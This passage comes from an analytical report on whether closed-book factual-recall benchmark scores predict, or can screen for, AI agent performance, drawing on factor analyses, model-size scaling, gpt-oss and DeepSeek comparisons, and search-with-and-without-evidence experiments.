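A benchmark's loading is its correlation with the general factor. The two agentic benchmarks among the ten, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, have loadings of 0.834 and 0.818. MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, has a loading of 0.825. If two benchmarks share only the general factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings, which is 0.69 for MMLU-Pro and Terminal-Bench and 0.68 for τ-bench and Terminal-Bench. Under that assumption, MMLU-Pro predicts Terminal-Bench scores about as well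 as τ-bench does.

This is probably the strongest statistical case for screening agents with questions that are cheap to run. But none of the ten benchmarks is an open recall test like SimpleQA. The factor also leaves about 30% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores unexplained (1 − 0.834²), and the 75% includes whatever release date and model size contribute.

#### Removing release date

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates how much of the general factor comes from newer models being better at everything. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, of which 19 have scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA Diamond, two sets of maths problems, and HumanEval (short programming exercises). The first component explained 90% of the variance.

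Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Release dates therefore inflate the general factor, but most of it remains after removing the trend over time.

The factor may also be weakening. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specializing. If that's right, a screening test that worked in 2023 would work less well now. But with only seven models in each group, chance could easily explain the difference.

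Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which of Krakauer's results fits the ranking claim least well. Krakauer takes this to suggest that coding and hard general knowledge are nearly independent, but the evidence is too weak to support that. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in the comparison, so the 95% interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.64 to 0.69. MMLU-Pro is also a newer test, so the comparison leaves out older models, and many of the newer ones probably score too close to the top of HumanEval for the test to distinguish them. The older MMLU test correlated with HumanEval at 0.76 or more across 19 models, even after Krakauer removed the effect of release date.

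Krakauer also argues that knowledge trades off against coding, because most correlations between benchmarks turn negative after subtracting the first component. But the subtraction would produce this pattern even without a trade-off. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average remaining correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

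#### Removing model size

Model size can inflate correlations in the same way. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice problems such as logical deduction and spotting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected for each model's size. In the gate example above, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that more than one in five rejected models were in the better half of agents.

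Kearns criticizes earlier factor models for ignoring the size of the language models, because their general factor can then act as a proxy for size. A standard factor model of the 19 tasks produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's model lets size influence the underlying abilities, and it replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing. In this model no single factor dominated, and the two largest accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

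The change to an S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for model size made almost no difference to the split. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and no adjustment for size, and its largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The split therefore doesn't show that the general factor was mostly model size. The fall in the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence of how much size contributes.

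### Epoch's second component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so Burnham calls it general capability.

The second component separates agentic work from vision and maths. Its largest positive weights are for The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSUniverse and OSWorld (operating a computer), and the Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a video game). Its largest negative weights are for two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham calls it "Claudiness".

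If this component is real, two models with the same general capability can differ in agentic ability. The twelve benchmarks with the most weight on general capability include SWE-bench Verified but none of the component's four main agentic benchmarks. A small factual-recall test could therefore track general capability closely and still miss part of agentic ability.

The evidence for Claudiness as a second dimension is weak, though. When Burnham compared it with the components that appear in random data of the same shape, it was only borderline significant. Burnham also had to estimate missing scores from similar models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gives some independent support for a second dimension. It found that two numbers per model are enough to approximate a table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, although the second number need not correspond to Claudiness.

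Burnham offers two explanations for why one component dominates. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do everything, so scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation. Burnham takes the second component as a little evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths.

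If the deep reading is right, a recall gate should stay fairly reliable as training methods change, because a model with very low recall would have little of the underlying ability and would probably be a poor agent. But there would be no particular reason to test recall. Any small test that tracked the underlying ability would do, and a reasoning test might track it better.

If the correlation depends on developers' choices, a recall gate works only while developers keep working on both recall and agentic skill. A developer could decide that a small model with a search engine doesn't need to store many facts, and devote the whole training budget to tool use. The gate would reject that model even if it used tools well, and correlations from earlier models could not be used to predict this error. Li found that recall stayed flat while reasoning scores rose, which suggests that this can happen.

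Burnham suggests testing the two readings by checking whether a benchmark that measures something unusual still correlates with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this when they gave ten models puzzles adapted from psychological tests. The models' average scores on the puzzles correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but one of the tests, which uses visual patterns, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the question, but the result shows that a general factor among popular benchmarks needn't extend to every new test.

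### Multiple-choice tests and open recall

The MMLU and GPQA benchmarks in these studies test knowledge, but they differ from a factual-recall test like SimpleQA in ways that matter for screening models.

A multiple-choice question displays the correct answer, so the model only has to recognize it or rule out the alternatives, whereas an open question requires the model to produce the answer. Many MMLU-Pro and GPQA questions also need several steps of reasoning, but most SimpleQA questions need almost none. A correlation between scores on GPQA and an agentic benchmark may therefore come from reasoning ability rather than factual recall.

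Guessing also makes multiple-choice scores hard to interpret at the bottom of the scale, where a gate has its cut-off. With four options, random guessing scores about 25% on average, and usually between 17% and 33% on a 100-question test. A model that scores 40% may have recalled only 20% of the answers and guessed the rest. Open questions about obscure names mostly avoid this problem because guesses are very rarely right.

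A multiple-choice test may also fail to show whether a model would have abstained. In Kearns's data, the scoring software takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so every model answers every question. Such a test can't measure the hallucination rate, which may matter a lot for tool use.

Answer format alone can change how models rank. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same 200 text puzzles in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. With multiple choice, Grok 4 Fast scored 69%, Claude Sonnet 4 56% and GPT-5 54%. When the models had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 scored 60.5%, Grok 4 Fast 55.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 38.5%. These are reasoning puzzles, so the result is only indirect evidence about factual questions.

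Results for multiple-choice knowledge tests may not hold for open recall, even if the two correlate strongly. If recall correlates with MMLU-Pro at 0.8, and MMLU-Pro correlates with Terminal-Bench at 0.69, as the general factor implies, the correlation between recall and Terminal-Bench could be anything from 0.12 to 0.99.

### The missing correlation

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a correlation between scores on a SimpleQA-type test and scores on an agentic benchmark. The 0.8 in the worked example comes from applying the formula to EffGen's scores and does not appear in the paper.

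The closest published comparison is by Jackson and colleagues, who plotted results on their recall test against Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, when two of the index's ten evaluations were agentic. They concluded that overall intelligence doesn't reliably predict strong stored knowledge or a low hallucination rate, but they didn't report a correlation coefficient. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, did well on their measure even though it scores below newer models on many other evaluations.

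However, their measure also penalizes wrong guesses. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a model that guesses a lot scores badly even if it has stored many facts. A model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against the ranking claim.

One earlier factor study, described by Kearns, did include open recall. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 34 tasks, including WikiFact, a test of facts from Wikipedia. WikiFact fell under a factor they called comprehension, which correlated at 0.51 with a separate reasoning factor and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. This fits the idea that recall depends more on size than on reasoning ability. But the comprehension factor also covered other tasks, such as summarizing text, and the study had no agentic benchmarks.

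| Study | Models | Open recall test | Agentic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EffGen* | 5 | SimpleQA | GAIA |
| Jackson and colleagues | 36 | AA-Omniscience | Two of the ten tests in the index |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | WikiFact | None |
| Epoch AI, correlations | At least 5 per pair | No separate result | No separate result |
| Epoch AI, components | Those with 8 or more scores | None among the main weights | Several |
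| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | None | Terminal-Bench and τ-bench |
| Krakauer, core analysis | 19 | None | None |
| Kearns | 4,395 | None | None |

The two studies with the most models have no open recall test. Only one study reports scores for both open recall and tool use or agentic ability without a penalty for guessing, and it has five models. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts agentic scores from questions that are cheap to run. It draws them from 19 benchmarks, which include MMLU and GPQA but no open recall test.

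The data to fill this gap probably already exist. According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI's capabilities index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including SimpleQA Verified, SWE-bench Verified and APEX-Agents. Not every model has a score on every benchmark, but anyone could calculate the correlation between factual-recall and agentic scores for the models that have both. The correlation would very likely be positive across models of all ages and sizes, but the correlation among models released within a few months of each other would be more useful for screening.

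## Models that recall little and act well

A single model can count against the floor claim. Every capable agent that scores below the cut-off is a false rejection, and finding a few doesn't require a large sample. Small models are the obvious place to look because they can store fewer facts.

### How recall depends on size

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) measured recall by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, which has 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32.

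An automated checker, SourceVerify, looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Matching fields add to the score, conflicting fields subtract from it, and missing fields don't count. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year, and no identifier, scores 0.6 out of 1. The team multiplied this score by a relevance score, so a real paper on the wrong topic scored 0. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors compared its verdicts with human ones. They agreed on 94.4% of ratings, and SourceVerify never marked an invented reference as real.

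Average recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. In the main comparison of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every word they process, size accounted for 79% of the variance in average recall (R² = 0.794). When the team added mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, total parameter count accounted for 71% of the variance across 28 models of both kinds.

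Smith and colleagues also fitted a curve for the dense models that takes the topic into account:

recall = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a score of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.37 for 80 billion and 0.62 for 400 billion. It explains about 60% of the variance across all pairs of models and topics.

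Some of the remaining variation in recall comes from differences between model families. Llama models consistently recalled more than expected for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models recalled less. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, about the same as Gemma 4 with 31 billion, while Qwen3 with 8 billion scored 0.05. Smith and colleagues suggest that training procedures and the choice of data explain these differences.

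OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 117 billion parameters, has one of the lowest recall scores for its size. It scored 0.14, while Mixtral 8x22B, with 141 billion parameters, scored 0.49. A minimum score of 0.30 would pass the 8-billion-parameter Llama and reject gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger. So screening models with a recall test filters them partly by size and partly by what developers chose to train them on.

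All of this evidence is about English-language academic references, which models may store better or worse than other facts. But gpt-oss also does badly on short factual questions.

### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, after training both to browse the web, run Python code and call developer-defined functions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for both closed-book recall and agentic tasks. The table compares the two models with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model from the same year.

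| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, wrong | τ-bench retail | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 54.8% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% | 68.1% |

The smaller model's recall is in the same 5–9% range as GPT-4o mini and the other weak models in SimpleQA's original results. Yet it fixed about three-fifths of the software problems and completed more than half of the retail tasks. The larger model completed two or three more of the 115 retail tasks than o4-mini.

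If an adequate agent is one that completes at least half of the retail tasks, all three models are adequate, and every rejection is false:

| SimpleQA cut-off | Models rejected |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | gpt-oss-20b |
| 20% | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b |
| 25% | All three |

Whether a gate wrongly rejects a model depends on the pass mark and the agentic benchmark. With a stricter pass mark of 60% on the retail tasks, gpt-oss-20b fails, and a gate at 10% makes no mistakes. But with the same pass mark on SWE-bench Verified, all three models pass again, and the gate at 10% wrongly rejects the smallest.

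The two gpt-oss models fit the ranking claim better than the floor claim. The larger one recalls more and scores higher on both agentic benchmarks. This is like case B in the invented example, where the order is right but the gate still rejects a good agent.

OpenAI also tested the models at three levels of reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 35.0% to 54.8% on the retail tasks and from 37.4% to 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The parameters are the same at every level, so the model holds the same facts. Longer reasoning can help a model recall some of them, but the retail tasks supply the orders and store policies, so most of the gain there probably comes from better planning and rule-following.

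gpt-oss-20b does know a good deal. It scored 85.3% on the multiple-choice MMLU, far more than guessing could explain. So it is a counterexample to gates that use obscure facts. A gate made of much easier questions might well have let it through.

#### The case against counting them as good agents

There are good reasons to doubt that these models are as capable as their agentic scores suggest. Jackson and colleagues judged gpt-oss-120b unsuitable for applications that depend on factual accuracy, because it so often gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. τ-bench hardly tests for this, because it supplies the facts and mainly checks the final state of the database. A model can do well on τ-bench and still invent facts in a research task where it must decide what to check.

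The models also have weaknesses in following instructions. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make a model break a rule that the developer had set. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78.0% of these attempts and the smaller one 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. An agent with access to customers' accounts needs to resist such attempts, but a test in which a simulated customer only wants to return a water bottle doesn't measure whether it can.

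So gpt-oss-120b could be a false rejection for one job and a correct rejection for another. Whether rejecting it is correct also depends on the date. By October 2026, *CivWorldBench* (2026) listed it with a score of 12 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 26 for Inkling, a newer open model. A company choosing an agent today might rightly reject gpt-oss-120b because newer models have become better at the work, not because of its recall.

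### Accuracy and hallucination rate come apart

OpenAI's model card defines the three models' hallucination rates as the share of all questions they answered wrongly. AA-Omniscience instead uses the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. By that definition, the rate is about 98% for gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini, and 94% for gpt-oss-120b. All three almost always guess when they don't know an answer, so their different totals of wrong answers mostly reflect how many facts they could recall.

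AA-Omniscience makes this distinction easier to study because models are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which an automated system wrote from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In the original 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. But Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%, so Grok 4 answered about 39% of all the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%.

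Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, about the same as gpt-oss-120b, but it had a lower hallucination rate, 26%. A gate requiring 20% accuracy would reject both models despite the difference in hallucination rate, which matters most for an agent with tools. Jackson and colleagues suggested that some low-recall models like Haiku may suit tool use, but they didn't test this by giving Haiku any tools.

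When Jackson and colleagues compare AA-Omniscience results with general capability, they mostly discuss hallucination. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience's main score, which they attribute to high hallucination rates. The paper doesn't compare accuracy alone with the Intelligence Index. It finds that larger models are clearly more accurate but don't consistently hallucinate less. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano got a better main score than other models of similar or larger size. This suggests that developers can train a small model to abstain even if they can't fit many more facts into it.

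Accuracy and the main score still favour different models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, which removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a main score of only 46. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one in the main score, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best main score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%.

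A gate that rejected every model with a hallucination rate above 50% would therefore reject the most accurate model on the test. Replacing accuracy with hallucination rate doesn't solve the problem of false rejections, because a closed-book test can't show whether a model that guesses without a search engine would search if it had one.

The size of the question set matters much less than what the questions measure. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991. The public set in the benchmark's original version contained a tenth of the questions. A few hundred questions can measure this kind of factual reliability well. If a small test rejects good agents, it may be measuring the wrong thing, and adding more questions wouldn't fix that.

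### Two comparisons from 2026

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published closed-book and agentic scores for two V4 models, V4 Flash with 284 billion parameters and V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion. Each can answer directly or reason first. Because both come from the same developer and generation, differences in training distort the comparison less than usual.

| Benchmark | Flash, maximum reasoning | Pro, no reasoning | Pro, maximum reasoning |
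|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 34.1% | 45.0% | 57.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.0% | 73.6% | 80.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.3% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 69.0% | 69.4% | 73.6% |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 47.8% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 56.9% | 59.1% | 67.9% |

With maximum reasoning, Flash recalls far less than Pro but fixes almost as many software problems. On Terminal-Bench, it trails Pro by 11 percentage points. DeepSeek attributes Flash's weaker results on factual questions and the most complex agentic work to its smaller size. Flash's lower recall therefore accompanied weaker agentic performance, but the gap was clear on only some benchmarks.

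The first two columns are a better test of a gate. A recall cut-off of 40% would reject Flash with maximum reasoning and pass Pro without reasoning, even though Flash is about as good an agent, or better. Flash leads on three of the table's five agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified by more than 5 points, and is only slightly behind on the other two.

A more extreme comparison is between Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 50 times as many parameters. In Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references, Gemma 4 scored 0.33 and V4 Pro scored 0.85, the highest of all 38 models. But they scored almost the same on *ITBench-AA*, in which an agent is given a record of a computer system's failure, including alerts and event logs, and must identify which components caused it. Gemma 4 got 37% and V4 Pro got 38%.

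Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 30% on the same benchmark. It has by far the best closed-book recall in DeepSeek's figures, at 75.6% on SimpleQA Verified, so a recall test would have ranked it first. It averaged 83 turns per task, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored 46%. *ITBench-AA* reports that models that investigate for too long tend to misidentify components that only show symptoms as the source of the fault. Better recall wouldn't obviously prevent this error.

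Whether Gemma 4 counts as a false rejection again depends on the pass mark. The best model on *ITBench-AA* scored only 47%, so no model would pass at 50%. At 35%, Gemma 4 and V4 Pro would pass and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail. Gemma 4's recall scores also come from a single prompt about references, and the model might do better on ordinary factual questions.

### Fourteen recent models

Individual cases can refute a strict floor claim, but someone looking for exceptions will find them. A list of models not chosen for their recall gives a better idea of how common exceptions are. Two developers published tables of this kind in 2026. DeepSeek's covers seven models from the spring, all at high reasoning settings. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers open models available in October, including seven with scores on both SimpleQA Verified and Terminal-Bench.

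The table below ranks the models as in the *EffGen* example, with tied models sharing the average of their ranks. Models with Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores come from DeepSeek's table, and those with 2.1 scores come from Reflection AI's.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | Terminal-Bench (version) | Recall rank | Agentic rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.1 | 56.9 (2.0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
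| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 35.8 | 56.4 (2.1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9 | 66.7 (2.0) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1 | 63.5 (2.0) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.9 | 81.0 (2.1) | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| Beam | 41.8 | 80.1 (2.1) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Inkling | 43.9 | 63.8 (2.1) | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.5 | 88.2 (2.1) | 8.5 | 12 | 12.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 44.5 | 90.6 (2.1) | 8.5 | 14 | 30.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | 75.1 (2.0) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
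| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2 | 65.4 (2.0) | 11 | 5 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.7 | 88.3 (2.1) | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57.9 | 67.9 (2.0) | 13 | 7 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | 68.5 (2.0) | 14 | 8 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 225.5, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 225.5 / (14 × 195) = 1 − 1353/2730 ≈ 0.50.

With only 14 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.82.

Combining the two tables also mixes different tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed problems with the instructions and environments in version 2.0, so scores on the two versions may not be comparable. The recall scores may also use different metrics. Reflection AI elsewhere labels Beam's score on SimpleQA Verified an F-score, which is at least as high as accuracy, whereas DeepSeek appears to report accuracy. Reflection AI probably took some of the other developers' scores from those developers' publications.

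Ranking the models within each table is therefore safer. In DeepSeek's table, the squared rank differences add up to 20, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 120/336 = 0.64. In Reflection AI's, they add up to 11.5, which gives 1 − 69/336 = 0.79. Two unrelated tests would rank seven models at least this similarly about 7% of the time for DeepSeek's result and 2% for Reflection AI's. Both results support the ranking claim for Terminal-Bench.

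Pooling old and new models lowered the correlation between recall and agentic scores here, although such pooling often inflates correlations. The seven models in Reflection AI's table average 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench than the seven in DeepSeek's table, but 4 points lower on SimpleQA Verified. Better agentic training or the new version of Terminal-Bench could explain this pattern. The mix of models also matters, because DeepSeek's table includes three closed models with fairly high recall.

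#### Other agentic benchmarks

The correlation with Terminal-Bench could be due to a lucky choice of benchmark. DeepSeek's table includes scores for all seven models on six other agentic benchmarks, and their rank correlations with SimpleQA Verified are very different.

| Agentic benchmark | Rank correlation with SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.64 |
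| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 0.54 |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.21 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 0.11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools (expert-level academic questions) | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | −0.25 |

The average is 0.31. Seven models are too few to establish the order in the table. For two unrelated tests, the correlation across seven models has a standard deviation of 0.41, so much of the spread could be chance. BrowseComp's first place is plausible, since stored facts should help a model guess where to look for an obscure answer and recognize it. GDPval-AA's correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.77 without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the best recall and the worst score for professional work.

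The models also have similar scores, which makes the correlations less reliable. On SWE-Bench Pro, all seven score between 52.6% and 58.6%, and OpenAI's audit found many of the tasks broken, so a slightly negative correlation there means little. Based on these figures, a strong relationship between recall and general agentic ability looks unlikely, but there could still be one on search tasks.

#### What a gate would have done

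If an adequate agent needs 60% on Terminal-Bench, only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra fail among the 14 models. They also have the two lowest recall scores, so a recall cutoff of 36% would reject only those two. This is the best evidence for a recall floor among current models.

That cut-off works so well partly because it was chosen using the same data. Nemotron's recall is only 1.1 points below that of Kimi K2.6, which passes, and a 1,000-question test has a margin of error of about 3 points at this level. If the evaluator had chosen 40%, the gate would also have rejected Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1. Both are adequate agents by this standard, so half the rejections would have been false. These two models also had the highest SWE-Bench Pro scores in DeepSeek's table.

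All 14 models also answer at least a third of the questions correctly. None scores nearly as low as gpt-oss-20b does on the original SimpleQA, so the table can't show what happens at very low recall, where the floor claim is most plausible.

The rejection of V4 Flash may already be out of date. DeepSeek released a refreshed version, with further fine-tuning, in the summer of 2026. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it solved 82.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than either Beam or GLM-5.2 in Reflection AI's table. The change of benchmark version can't explain all of the improvement from 56.9%, since Nemotron 3 Ultra still scored only 56.4% on version 2.1. Developers usually have little reason to teach a model obscure facts when they fine-tune it for agentic work. If the refreshed model's recall stayed near 34%, the gate that made no mistakes on the 14 models would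 now reject one of the better open agents.

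## Experiments that separate recall from tool use

Comparing different models can't show whether agents fail because they lack the facts on a recall test, since models that differ in recall also differ in size and training. Some experiments avoid this problem by testing the same model while changing whether it has tools, which documents it can find, or which facts it has stored.

### The same questions with and without search

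*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models without tools on four benchmarks that are supposed to require them: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model had four attempts at every question and got credit if at least one was right.

Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. BrowseComp's questions were tested during its creation to confirm that models of the time couldn't solve them, but MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them from memory. The model may have recalled some answers from the benchmark itself, since they have leaked into public data.

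Search helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest closed-book score on BrowseComp, 20.4%, and gained 49.4 points from search. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest and gained only 28.5 points. With search, they scored 69.8% and 73.0%, so the gap between them shrank from 24 points to 3.

The result shows that search can make up for most of a large difference in recall, but not that DeepSeek V4 Pro is a much better searcher. MiniMax already answered 44.5% of the questions without search, so it had less room to improve. As a share of the questions each model had missed, the gains were 62% for DeepSeek and 51% for MiniMax. The team also switched off DeepSeek's reasoning in the closed-book runs, which probably lowered its starting score and exaggerated its gain.

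#### Removing the evidence

The team next used BrowseComp-Plus, which has a fixed library of documents, and removed every document that supported a correct answer. The agents could still search but could find only irrelevant or misleading pages. An agent that had memorized the answer could have ignored those pages and given it.

All six models did worse than they had with no search. The average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. Records of ordinary searches suggest why. More than half of the agents' queries were based on information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search did return a supporting document, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from stored knowledge and then search for confirmation.

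The instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that dropped an answer it couldn't confirm was arguably following the search prompt.

### How stored answers inflate a correlation

Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share m of the questions in a search benchmark, and finds a share s of the remaining answers by searching. Its score is

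m + (1 − m)s,

which is the earlier lookup formula for a task that needs one fact. If two models each find half of the answers they lack, but one has stored 20% of the answers and the other 45%, they score 60% and 72.5%. The second model looks like a better searcher although both search equally well.

Across many models, this can produce a correlation between recall and "search" ability when the two are unrelated. Suppose m averages 30%, s averages 50%, and they vary independently and by the same amount from model to model. Near those averages, an extra point of m adds 0.5 points to the score and an extra point of s adds 0.7. If a recall test measures m perfectly, its correlation with the benchmark is

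0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.58.

If no model has stored any of the answers, the correlation falls to zero. The correlation of 0.86 between SimpleQA Verified and BrowseComp in DeepSeek's table could be partly due to models having stored some of the answers.

For some jobs, the inflated correlation is still the more useful figure. Guessing an answer and then checking it is a good way to do research, and an agent that answers questions about well-documented history will also benefit in real use from answers it has memorized. The correlation is misleading when the agent will work on new events or private records.

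### Questions about fresh facts

*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a benchmark of the same name, designed to prevent models from answering from memory. Annotators wrote 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The facts came from databases of news, films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and the team left out widely reported events. People found the new questions about as hard as BrowseComp's, solving 31% of the new ones and 30% of BrowseComp's.

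Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 13.8 to 35.8 points lower than their BrowseComp scores. The table shows the six models also tested with the evidence removed. In the first two columns, a question counts as correct if any of four attempts succeeded. The last two columns average over the attempts.

| Model | Closed-book, BrowseComp-Plus | Search, evidence removed | Search, BrowseComp | Search, LiveBrowseComp |
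|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| GLM-5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | 59.0% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | 60.6% | 30.5% |

MiniMax M2.5 has by far the best closed-book score and the worst on fresh facts. The rank correlation between closed-book and search scores is 0.26 on BrowseComp and −0.14 on LiveBrowseComp. This difference is in the direction we would expect if stored answers inflated BrowseComp scores.

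Six models are too few to establish this, though, and a different recall test, SimpleQA Verified, gives the opposite pattern. DeepSeek's table has SimpleQA Verified scores for five of the 11 models. For those five, the rank correlation between SimpleQA Verified and search scores is −0.10 on BrowseComp and 0.70 on LiveBrowseComp, but five models are also too few to establish a pattern.

*LiveBrowseComp* also concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on fresh questions. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, though its published scores give 0.77. Without DeepSeek V3.2, the correlation is 0.92. Nearly all the models scored much lower on fresh questions, but the better searchers mostly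 still ranked higher.

Stored knowledge may still help with the fresh questions. One starts from a software flaw disclosed in 2026, but then asks for the year of an older flaw in an email marketing tool. A model that has stored facts about such tools could search more efficiently even though it can't answer from memory. The benchmark therefore shows that agents can find answers they haven't stored. Jackson and colleagues doubt that agents could do so with very little background knowledge, and the benchmark doesn't test this.

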